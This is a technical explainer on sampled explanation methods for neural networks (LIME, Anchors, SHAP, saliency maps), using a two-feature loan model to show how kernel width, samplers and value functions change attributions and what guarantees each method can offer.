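# LIME, SHAP and saliency maps: how sampled explanations of neural networks work, and why they cannot guarantee what a model does elsewhere

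## What a sampled explanation is and what it can claim

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model is most often a neural network, which computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units whose weights are set by training. A trained network may have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why it gave a particular output, so these methods examine the network's behaviour instead. LIME and SHAP run the network on a limited set of altered or reference inputs and use the outputs to calculate a number for each part of the input. Most saliency maps start from the slope of the output at the input itself and display the result as a coloured image. All of these explanations are based on a small part of the network's possible behaviour, and much of the research on the methods examines how far the explanations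 hold for inputs that nobody tried.

### The model as a function

Here, a model is a function f that takes a value for each feature and returns an output, such as a class or a probability. A feature is one item of the input, such as a word in a text, a pixel, or a patient's age, which is an example from *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes some small classifiers using tables with one row for every possible input. One example is a neural network with two yes/no inputs that outputs 1 whenever max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is greater than 0, which means that at least one input is 1. Raising the constant to 1.5 makes the network output 1 only when both inputs are 1.

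Let x₁ stand for high income, x₂ for high savings and an output of 1 for a loan. The altered network is then a small loan model, and four rows describe everything it does:

| High income (x₁) | High savings (x₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The applicant whose prediction needs explaining has both features, so their prediction is f(1, 1) = 1. With only two features, the table is a complete explanation. But each further yes/no feature doubles the number of rows, so a table for thirty features would have more than a billion, too many for anyone to read.

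An explanation is "post hoc" if it is produced after the model has been trained. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses the term for methods that can be applied to existing models of text, as opposed to models constrained from the start to be interpretable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) similarly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it.

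A "local" explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ask that an explanation match the model near the input. They warn that this local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature can matter near one input and hardly matter elsewhere. However, a local explanation need not come from nearby inputs. SHAP explains one prediction, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, class it with the methods that use the model's behaviour on reference examples, some of which may be far from the input.

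An attribution is a number given to each feature as its share in, or influence on, one prediction. The loan applicant's prediction has two attributions, one for income and one for savings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP as a way of assigning these numbers. Attributions can be positive or negative. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. When the features are pixels, attributions are usually displayed as a saliency map, which *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes as a picture of the regions that the method determined to be important for the prediction. The paper adds that practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not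 know which method produced it.

### Choosing inputs, running the model, summarising

LIME, SHAP and their relatives all choose some inputs, run the model on each, and summarise the outputs. A query is one run of the model on one chosen input. Many of the chosen inputs are perturbations, which are altered copies of the input being explained. The sampler is the rule that picks the inputs, usually with some randomness. LIME summarises the outputs by fitting a surrogate, a simple and usually linear model, to them. SHAP averages how much the output changes when a feature joins various groups of other features. None of this requires looking inside the network. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues for this separation of explanation from model because a method that only needs outputs works on any model. But all the evidence then has to come from queries, which take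 time. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain each prediction of Google's Inception image network.

The choice of inputs affects the explanation. Covert and colleagues show that 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, measure a feature's influence by simulating its removal. They describe each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines (such as the prediction or the prediction error) and how it summarises the effects. A network with two inputs cannot run on one, so a method must replace the removed feature with some value. Some methods insert a fixed value from a single reference input, called the baseline. Others draw values from a set of reference inputs, called the background data.

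In the loan model, the measured effect of "high savings" depends heavily on how one removes it from the applicant. Setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, a drop of 1. Drawing the savings value from the bank's past customers, nine in ten of whom had high savings, gives an average output of 0.9, a drop of only 0.1. The model, the applicant and the arithmetic of the summary are the same in both cases.

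Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, build this dependence into their definition. They treat an explanation method as a statistic of a function. The method takes the function f, a probability distribution over inputs and a particular point x, and returns a short list of numbers. If a method uses the distribution, an attribution reported without it is only partly specified, like an average reported without its population.

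A procedure that samples at random approximates an exact quantity, called its estimand, which it would reach with unlimited samples. Suppose the sampler tosses a fair coin for each of the two loan features, and the summary reports the share of outputs equal to 1. The estimand is one quarter, though ten queries might give one tenth or four tenths. More queries bring the estimate closer to one quarter, but they can't show whether one quarter is the number anybody needed. Bordt and colleagues emphasize this problem by separating a method's mathematical form from its interpretation, meaning a clear relation to a question that people actually ask. They compare explanations to the p-value, which has a precise definition but which people still mistake for the probability that a hypothesis is true.

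### Where gradients differ

The gradient of a model at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes by a tiny amount. Covert and colleagues call these tiny changes "infinitesimal perturbations". Software computes all the slopes together by working backwards from the output through the layers. This requires access to the network's weights but no altered copies of the input, so a plain gradient map doesn't use a sampler or remove features.

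Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the model over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the misfit. Adding random noise to the input and shrinking that noise to zero gives the plain gradient. Two well-known refinements use a wider neighbourhood. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline to the input, so both again depend on a choice of points.

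A slope describes a function only near the point where it is measured. For an applicant with high income but without high savings, the quantity max(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, 0) inside the loan network is 0, because x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is −0.5. A slight increase in either feature leaves it at 0, so both slopes are zero, even though high savings would turn this applicant's refusal into a loan. The gradient also describes fractional values, such as half a "yes", which no applicant can have.

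### Why people want explanations that reach further

People use explanations to learn more than what the model did with one input, which the prediction already shows. One common purpose is to find irrelevant cues. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to the word "Posting", which was part of the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the outcome, and Bilodeau and colleagues mention a watermark on an X-ray. In each case, the worry is that the model will rely on the cue for later messages or patients, where it will be worthless.

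Another purpose of an explanation is to advise applicants. Someone refused by the loan model wants to know what to change. Running the model once on an amended application shows whether a specific change would reverse the decision. General advice, such as "higher savings never hurt", is a claim about many rows of the table.

Auditors also care about rows they have not seen, because they need to know whether the reason given for one decision would apply to everybody in the same position. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cite the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. They hold that the developer cannot simply invent an explanation, and that there should ideally be some way to verify or contest it.

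### Three grades of claim

An explanation can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is a record of the queries made, such as *"With high income and without high savings, the model output 0."* If the model has no randomness, this record is certain, but it covers only the inputs queried. Two yes/no features give four possible inputs, and the model may output 0 or 1 for each, so sixteen different models are possible. The applicant's own prediction rules out eight of them, and each further query halves the number left, so four queries in total identify the loan model completely. With thirty features, there are more than a billion possible inputs, and 5,000 queries fix the output for at most 5,000 of them. The model could output anything for the rest unless we assume something about it, for instance that its output changes slowly.

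Günther and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They take the set of functions that the model might be, keep those that give the same prediction at the input, and then keep only those that would also have received the same explanation. They define an explanation as informative if the last set is less complex than the one before it. They measure complexity with a quantity from learning theory that expresses roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

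A statistical claim describes an average or proportion over inputs drawn from a named distribution, such as *"If a fair coin decides each feature, the model outputs 1 for a quarter of applicants."* It covers inputs that nobody queried, but only in aggregate, and it changes with the distribution. The loan model approves half of high-income applicants if a coin decides their savings, but 90% if the applicants resemble the bank's past customers.

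A universal claim covers every input in a stated region, such as *"The model outputs 0 for every applicant without high income, whatever their savings."* One counterexample refutes it. Queries that agree with it do not establish it unless they cover the whole region, but a proof may. In this example, if x₁ is 0, then x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is at most −0.5, so the output is 0, which proves the claim. Marques-Silva works with claims of this kind, written as logical statements that must hold for all assignments of values. The most important kind for explanation is the sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, which is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take within a stated region. Lack of high income is a sufficient reason for refusal. For the approved applicant, the sufficient reason has to contain both features, because the model refuses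 people with only one of them.

Ordinary wording blurs the last two grades. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which explains predictions by if-then rules, gives the example of a model that will "almost always" predict a salary of at most $50,000 for a person not educated beyond high school, "regardless of the other features". The claim is statistical because the rule holds only with high probability, but a hurried reader remembers only the second phrase. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) starts from the stronger intuition that if "contains a zebra" justifies classing a picture as savannah, then any picture with a zebra should get the same class. But the measure it derives from this intuition is a matter of degree and depends on a distribution over pictures, so an explanation can score highly even if the model classes some pictures with zebras differently.

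A "guarantee" here means either a universal claim that someone has established or a statistical claim with a stated error bound and a stated distribution. For example, "Among applicants drawn at random from last year's files, the approval rate is within three percentage points of 25%, by a procedure that misses at most one time in twenty" would qualify. "Income has weight 0.4" is not a guarantee, however many queries it is based on, unless someone states which quantity the 0.4 estimates, over which inputs, and how far off it may be. When Marques-Silva writes that model-agnostic methods "offer no guarantees of rigor", he means the universal kind. He objects that the same explanation can be consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one.

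## How LIME and Anchors fit a simple model or rule to sampled inputs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of an input by switching parts of it off at random. It fits a linear surrogate model to the network's outputs on these copies and uses the surrogate's coefficients as attributions. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead uses altered copies to search for an if-then rule. More recent methods fit surrogates to language models, whose inputs can contain a thousand words or more.

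### The LIME procedure

LIME first describes the input with on/off features that a person can recognise. In a text, each feature is a word. In an image, each feature is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike. In a table, LIME divides each column into bins, four by default, and a feature is on when its value falls in the same bin as the original value. The model may use different features, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). In the original input, every feature is on.

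The sampler then creates perturbations. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, it picks at random how many features to keep, and then which ones. LIME turns each on/off list back into a real input, for instance by deleting words or greying out superpixels, and queries the model. It gives each perturbation z a weight that depends on the distance D(x, z) from the original input x:

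π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A perturbation at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02. Finally, LIME looks for the linear function g that makes the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the on/off list that belongs to z. To keep the explanation short, g may use only K features. LIME picks them with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 on a photograph showing an acoustic guitar, for which the Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. The superpixels that LIME selected for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

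The user has to choose the number of samples, the kernel width and what replaces a removed part. Taking more samples only reduces random error, but changing the kernel width or the replacement changes the quantity being estimated. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), lists common replacements, which are an average colour for superpixels, deletion or a placeholder such as "UNK" for words, and either a random draw or a fixed reference value for table columns. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify LIME by its perturbation distribution because that distribution determines which inputs count as local. They want every study that uses such attributions to report the distribution.

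Ribeiro and colleagues mention two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching superpixels on and off cannot reveal this, since the tone runs through all of them. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear function that fits it. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled inputs and showing the result to the user.

### The loan model with all four rows

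The loan model from the previous section approves only applicants with both high income and high savings. It has just four possible inputs, so LIME can query all of them and no sampling error remains. If all four rows have equal weight, the least-squares fit is easy to work out by hand. The average output is 0.5 among rows with high income and 0 among rows without it, so the coefficient of income is 0.5. The same holds for savings. The intercept must bring the average prediction to the average output of 0.25, which makes it −0.25:

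g = −0.25 + 0.5 · income + 0.5 · savings

For the approved applicant, g gives −0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, although the model's output is 1. More queries can't remove this error, because the model has no other inputs to query and a straight-line formula can't give 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

With a narrower kernel, where σ is about 0.67 and D² is the number of features switched off, rows with one feature off have a weight of 1/9 and the row with both off has a weight of 1/81. Both coefficients then rise to 0.9, and the intercept falls to −0.81.

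| High income | High savings | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The fit with the narrow kernel is nearly right for the applicant but worse for people with neither feature. Income's attribution is 0.5 in one fit and 0.9 in the other, and both are exact. An applicant who is told only that income's attribution is 0.9 learns little without knowing the kernel width. If a random sampler had missed one of the rows, the coefficients could have been different again.

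### What LIME converges to

For larger models, nobody can query every row, but mathematics can sometimes tell where LIME's coefficients would settle with unlimited samples. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, work this out for tables when the model is itself linear, with slope a_j for feature j. They assume that the perturbations follow a normal distribution, and they drop the limit of K features. The coefficient of feature j then approaches

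β_j = −a_j · θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j))

Here α_j is the weighted share of samples that fall in the same bin as the original value. The weighted samples form a bell curve, and θ_j is proportional to the difference in the curve's height between the upper and lower edges of the bin. The whole factor after a_j equals the average of feature j inside the bin minus its average outside, both computed with LIME's weights.

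Under this formula, a feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its coefficient also goes to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with a model of ten features that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂. With 10,000 samples in each of 20 runs, LIME gave clearly non-zero coefficients to the first two features only. These coefficients, around 11.4 and −4.1, had the right signs but differed in size, although the two slopes are equal in size. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the size of LIME's coefficients.

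They also found that a feature's coefficient can be zero even when the model uses the feature. If the centre of the bell curve lies exactly in the middle of the bin, the curve has the same height at both edges, so θ_j and the coefficient are zero, however large the slope. A narrow kernel puts this centre closer to the original input and a wide one puts it closer to the average of the data, so some width in between may put it in the middle of the bin. In the ten-feature example, reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature's coefficient zero, while the first feature's stayed non-zero. A user who saw only this explanation would conclude that the model ignores x₂. In 2020, Garreau and von Luxburg had no well-founded rule for choosing the width. They also proved that the surrogate's value at the original input is generally wrong even for these linear models, because the bins discard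 information, so results like the loan model's 0.75 are not limited to small tables.

Later papers extend the analysis beyond linear models. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the large-sample limit of the explanations that LIME's default software produces. It finds misleading artefacts when the model divides the input space into boxes and gives a constant output in each, as decision trees do. For text, however, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations for simple decision trees as well as linear models. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

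All of these results describe the limit of infinitely many samples, and a real run can be far from it. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain sample size is sufficient for LIME to converge, but that size grows exponentially with the number of features.

These problems have led to many variants of LIME. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025. They sort the proposed improvements by the step they change (making features, sampling, fitting or display) and by which of five problems they address: samples that miss the local decision boundary, surrogates that fit badly, displays that people can't interpret, results that vary between runs, and slow computation. They warn that these problems are connected. For example, making an explanation more local can make it slower to compute. Their website tracks new variants, and they present no single version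 as the replacement for the original.

### Anchors

A LIME explanation does not state where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that judges the sentiment of sentences. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader may expect "not" to be positive in other sentences too. In "not very good", it is nothing of the kind. Anchors therefore returns a rule with explicit conditions, such as *"If the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive."*

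In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) describe a LIME or Anchors explanation as a region around the input paired with a simple classifier for that region. For Anchors with numerical features, the region is a box and the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in it. LIME uses a linear classifier and leaves the region implicit. The error of an explanation is the share of inputs in the region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. An outsider can estimate this share only from inputs that fall inside the region, so checking a very small region requires many inputs.

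Anchors measures a rule's precision and coverage. Precision is the probability that the model gives the original prediction when the sampler changes everything except the features named in the rule. Coverage is the probability that the rule applies to an input from the sampler. Among rules with high enough precision, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It cannot calculate a candidate rule's precision exactly, so it samples inputs that satisfy the rule, queries the model on them and computes a confidence interval. To save queries, a multi-armed bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps sampling the best candidate so far and its closest alternative until the first is clearly better or the two are nearly equal. The search carries the ten best candidates into each round, so that one bad early choice does not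 spoil the result. It accepts a rule only when the lower end of the confidence interval exceeds the required precision τ. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default code for text looks for the shortest rule instead of calculating coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the required precision τ to 0.95 and the permitted risk of error δ to 0.05. With these settings, at least 95% of the sampler's inputs that satisfy an anchor's rule should get the same prediction, and the procedure is wrong about this at most 5% of the time. This is a statistical guarantee, which LIME's coefficients lack. But even when the 95% claim is true, up to 5% of these inputs may get a different prediction, and the claim doesn't limit how many inputs from any other source may do so.

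In the loan model, a rule's precision can depend heavily on the sampler. The rule "high income", as an explanation of the approval, has a precision of 0.5 if the sampler sets the applicant's savings by coin flip and 0.9 if it draws them from the bank's past customers. At a bank where 97% of past customers had high savings, the precision would be 0.97 and the rule would qualify as an anchor, even though the model refuses every high-income applicant without high savings. The rule "no high income", the sufficient reason for a refusal, has a precision of exactly 1 under any sampler, but sampling alone could not distinguish it from a rule with rare exceptions.

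Ribeiro and colleagues chose a different sampler for each type of data. For tables, the sampler keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it lays another picture over every superpixel outside the rule, which they concede is "quite unrealistic". Inception still classified some of these composites as "beagle" with over 90% confidence, including one with a dog's head on a human body. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that LIME removes every occurrence of a selected word, while Anchors handles each occurrence separately. The two methods can therefore explain the same sentence using different sets of altered sentences.

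Real data are a harder test than the sampler's own output. Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to unseen rows from three datasets about income, reoffending and loans, with three types of model for each. When a rule applied, it predicted the model's output correctly in 93.4% to 99.7% of cases on average. LIME's linear function, applied to every unseen row however distant, was correct in 65.7% to 81.0% of cases. This comparison favours Anchors, because LIME's function is meant to hold only near the row it explains. An average anchor also applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of the rows.

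Near a decision boundary, a rule can become almost as long as the input. For one man with a predicted 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded attributes. This rule shows that almost any change would alter the prediction, but hardly anything about other people. Ribeiro and colleagues think a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases, provided the reader does not generalise from it.

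### Surrogates for language models

A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a complete answer also has a probability. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this probability to find which sentences of a supplied document led the model to its answer. It deletes a random selection of sentences, calculates the probability of the original answer given the rest, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso and uses the coefficients as the attributions. The method is LIME with two changes. It weights all selections equally instead of by distance, and its surrogate predicts log(p/(1 − p)) instead of the probability p, because a linear model's output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

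In one example, the document had 98 sentences, but fitting the surrogate took only 32 queries. This is possible because only a few sentences usually matter for a given answer, and the Lasso looks for solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Here two sentences mattered, and a linear surrogate fits this case well because deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

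Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the surrogate on random deletions, or ablations, not used in the fit. For each one, they add up the coefficients of the remaining sentences, then compare the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the actual probabilities. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical. They report high correlations for two language models on three question-answering and summarising benchmarks. With 32 queries, their method consistently did better than attributions from gradients, the model's attention weights or textual similarity. When a malicious instruction hidden in a document had changed the model's answer, the method also gave that instruction the highest attribution more than 95% of the time.

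Linear surrogates have more difficulty with words that depend on each other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the model's judgement from positive to negative, so "never fails" works as a unit. A method that gives each word a single score credits "never" and "fails" separately, and a reader might think that the model treats "fails" as praise. The loan model has the same structure, since neither feature contributes anything alone.

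SPEX adds terms for combinations of features to the surrogate. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination, which mathematicians call a Fourier transform. For the loan model, with x₁ for income and x₂ for savings, the sum is

f = ¼ − ¼(−1)^x₁ − ¼(−1)^x₂ + ¼(−1)^(x₁+x₂)

The first three terms are the linear surrogate from the four-row fit. The last term is for the pair, and omitting it causes the error of 0.25 in every row. A thousand features have far too many combinations to try, so SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and that most of these involve few features. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy channels, so that it can decode the important combinations from the outputs. With the published settings, a thousand features still require tens of thousands of queries.

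Kang and colleagues measure fit by R² on 10,000 random masks per input. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The linear surrogate of the loan model has an R² of two thirds, and adding the pair term raises it to 1. On film reviews and two sets of reading-comprehension questions, SPEX improved on methods that don't model combinations by up to 20% for long inputs. The tests used DistilBERT and a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which are both small by current standards.

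Held-out tests of this kind give good statistical evidence about how the surrogate performs on random deletions, in which each part of the input has an even chance of staying, because the test masks are new and numerous. But a typical test input lacks about half of its parts, and users never submit such texts. Suppose a model behaves in a special way only when twenty particular sentences are all present. A random mask keeps all twenty about once in a million times, so 10,000 test masks would probably never show the behaviour, and the surrogate could score almost perfectly without reproducing it. The complete document contains all twenty sentences, so the surrogate would be wrong about the input it was meant to explain.

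## How SHAP shares a prediction among features

LIME's equal-weight fit gave the approved loan applicant 0.75 when the model gave 1. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) avoids this error by dividing the difference between the prediction and a reference output among the features, so that their shares always add up to the whole difference. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a fair way to split what players earn together.

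### The Shapley formula

In SHAP, the players are the features. A coalition S is a set of known features, and the value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only those features are known. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that lack feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features are revealed in random order. The second is the amount that feature i adds to the coalition. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

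For the approved loan applicant, take "neither high income nor high savings" as the baseline. The whole change then comes from whichever feature arrives second:

| Order of revealing | Change due to income | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 0 | 1 |
| Savings, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A sampler that draws a single order gives one feature all the credit and the other none, although the exact attribution is 0.5 each. With ten random orders, the sampler estimates income's attribution as the share of orders in which income came second, which typically misses 0.5 by about 0.16. With a thousand orders, the typical error is about 0.016.

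### Completeness and linearity

Completeness, also called efficiency or local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is 1 − 0 in the example. It holds because, within any one order, each change begins where the previous one ended, so the changes add up to the prediction minus the reference output. Completeness therefore holds for a single order as well as for the average. The attributions 0 and 1 add up to 1, just as 0.5 and 0.5 do, so a correct total is no evidence that the sampler drew enough orders.

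Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs. An ensemble that averages five networks therefore has the average of their attributions. The other two classical properties are symmetry, which means that features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal attributions, and the null-player or dummy property, which means that a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy all four properties.

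Lundberg and Lee derive the same uniqueness result from a different list of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall. They conclude that additive methods not based on Shapley values violate either local accuracy or consistency. The properties determine how to share the total once the value function v is given, but not what the model's output "without" a feature should be.

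### Two value functions

With a single baseline, v(S) is the model's output on an input that takes the known features from the applicant and the rest from the baseline. With background data, there are two common ways to average. Write x for the input being explained, X for a random row of the background data, and R for the features outside S. The interventional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

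It fills in the absent features from a random row, whatever that row's values are for the known features. The observational value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

It averages only over rows that agree with the input on the known features.

Suppose the background data are four past customers. Two have high income and high savings, one has high savings only, and one has neither.

| | Interventional | Observational |
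|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(income known) | 0.75 | 1 |
| v(savings known) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of income | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| Attribution of savings | 0.125 | 0.083 |

The two versions differ in the second row. The interventional version combines the applicant's high income with each of the four customers' savings. One of the resulting inputs has high income without high savings, a combination no customer had. The observational version uses only the two customers with high income, both of whom the model approves. The attributions add up to 0.5 in both columns because the model already approves half of the background customers.

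Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational expectation, but to estimate it they assumed independent features, which turns it into the interventional expectation. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that popular SHAP algorithms typically compute interventional values. The two versions agree when the features are independent. Otherwise, the observational version also credits a feature with the information it carries about correlated features, as Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) show in *GRANITE*, and the two versions can conflict.

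The interventional version is popular partly because a program can fill in absent features from any row. The conditional version needs rows that match the known features, and these soon run out as the number of known features grows. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) write in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* that there is no ideal way to approximate the conditional distribution.

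### When exact calculation is possible

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, and each may require a model query for every background row. For small inputs, a computer can evaluate every coalition, whatever the model. Fourteen features, for example, form 16,384 coalitions. For larger inputs, an exact method has to use the structure of the model.

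In a linear model, the interventional attribution of feature i is its weight wᵢ times the difference between the feature's value and its average in the background data. The feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so a single ordering of the features gives the same attribution as averaging over all orderings.

Decision trees also allow exact calculation in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Marzouk and colleagues prove this for interventional and baseline SHAP, and extend it to ensembles that add up the numerical outputs of their trees. The calculation is computationally hard for ensembles that output a class. Observational SHAP is hard to compute even for a single tree when the distribution is the one given by a dataset.

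A small change to a model can make its SHAP values hard to compute. Logistic regression is a linear formula passed through an S-shaped function, yet Van den Broeck and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing its SHAP values is #P-hard, even when the features are independent. (#P is a class of counting problems, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of them.) The same holds for networks built from sigmoid units. Marzouk and colleagues find that SHAP values are hard to compute for several kinds of neural network even with a single baseline, which is the simplest value function.

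Some networks are exceptions too. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that exact calculation takes polynomial time for binarized networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, if the width stays below a fixed limit. Limiting the depth instead does not help. The paper also gives fast exact methods for tensor trains, which store a huge table of outputs as a chain of small tables. All these hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be easier. In practice, however, computing SHAP values for an ordinary network with many features requires sampling.

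### Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. The sampler draws a random order, starts with no known features, reveals them one by one and records how much each feature changes the coalition's value. One order requires d + 1 coalition values and yields one change for every feature. The estimate for a feature is its average change over the orders drawn.

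Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same quantity from a regression. It fits a linear function to the values of coalitions, much as LIME fits one to perturbations, but with a weight that comes from Shapley's formula:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's weight falls steadily as more features are switched off, whereas this weight is high for coalitions that contain nearly all or nearly none of the features. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so in practice the fitted function must match the model exactly on both. If the regression includes all coalitions, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

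In the loan model with the baseline "neither present", this requirement means the two coefficients must add up to 1. The coalitions "income only" and "savings only" have equal weights and a value of 0, so the fit minimises φ₁² + φ₂² and again gives 0.5 and 0.5. The resulting function matches the model for the applicant and the baseline, but gives 0.5 for each of the other two rows, where the model outputs 0. All of Kernel SHAP's error is therefore in those two rows, whereas LIME's equal-weight fit spread its error evenly over all four.

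For larger inputs, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to their weights and solves a smaller regression. The standard software adds two important refinements. It avoids drawing the same coalition twice when there are few coalitions. It also uses paired sampling: whenever it draws a coalition, it also takes the complement, the set of all the other features.

Paired sampling worked well for years before anyone could fully explain why. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain it by splitting a value function into an odd part and an even part. Swapping a coalition for its complement changes the sign of the odd part, [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2, and leaves the even part unchanged. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Paired sampling makes the regression fit the two parts separately, so the even part no longer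 affects the estimate.

### Sampling background rows

Both procedures sample coalitions. For each coalition S, they also need its value v(S), which is usually an average over background rows sampled from a larger dataset. Either kind of sampling can make SHAP's attributions inaccurate.

Linearity makes the second level easy to see. Interventional attributions are the averages of the attributions that each background row would give as a single baseline. For the four past customers above, these are:

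| Background customer | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| High income and savings | 0 | 0 |
| High income and savings | 0 | 0 |
| High savings only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.125 |

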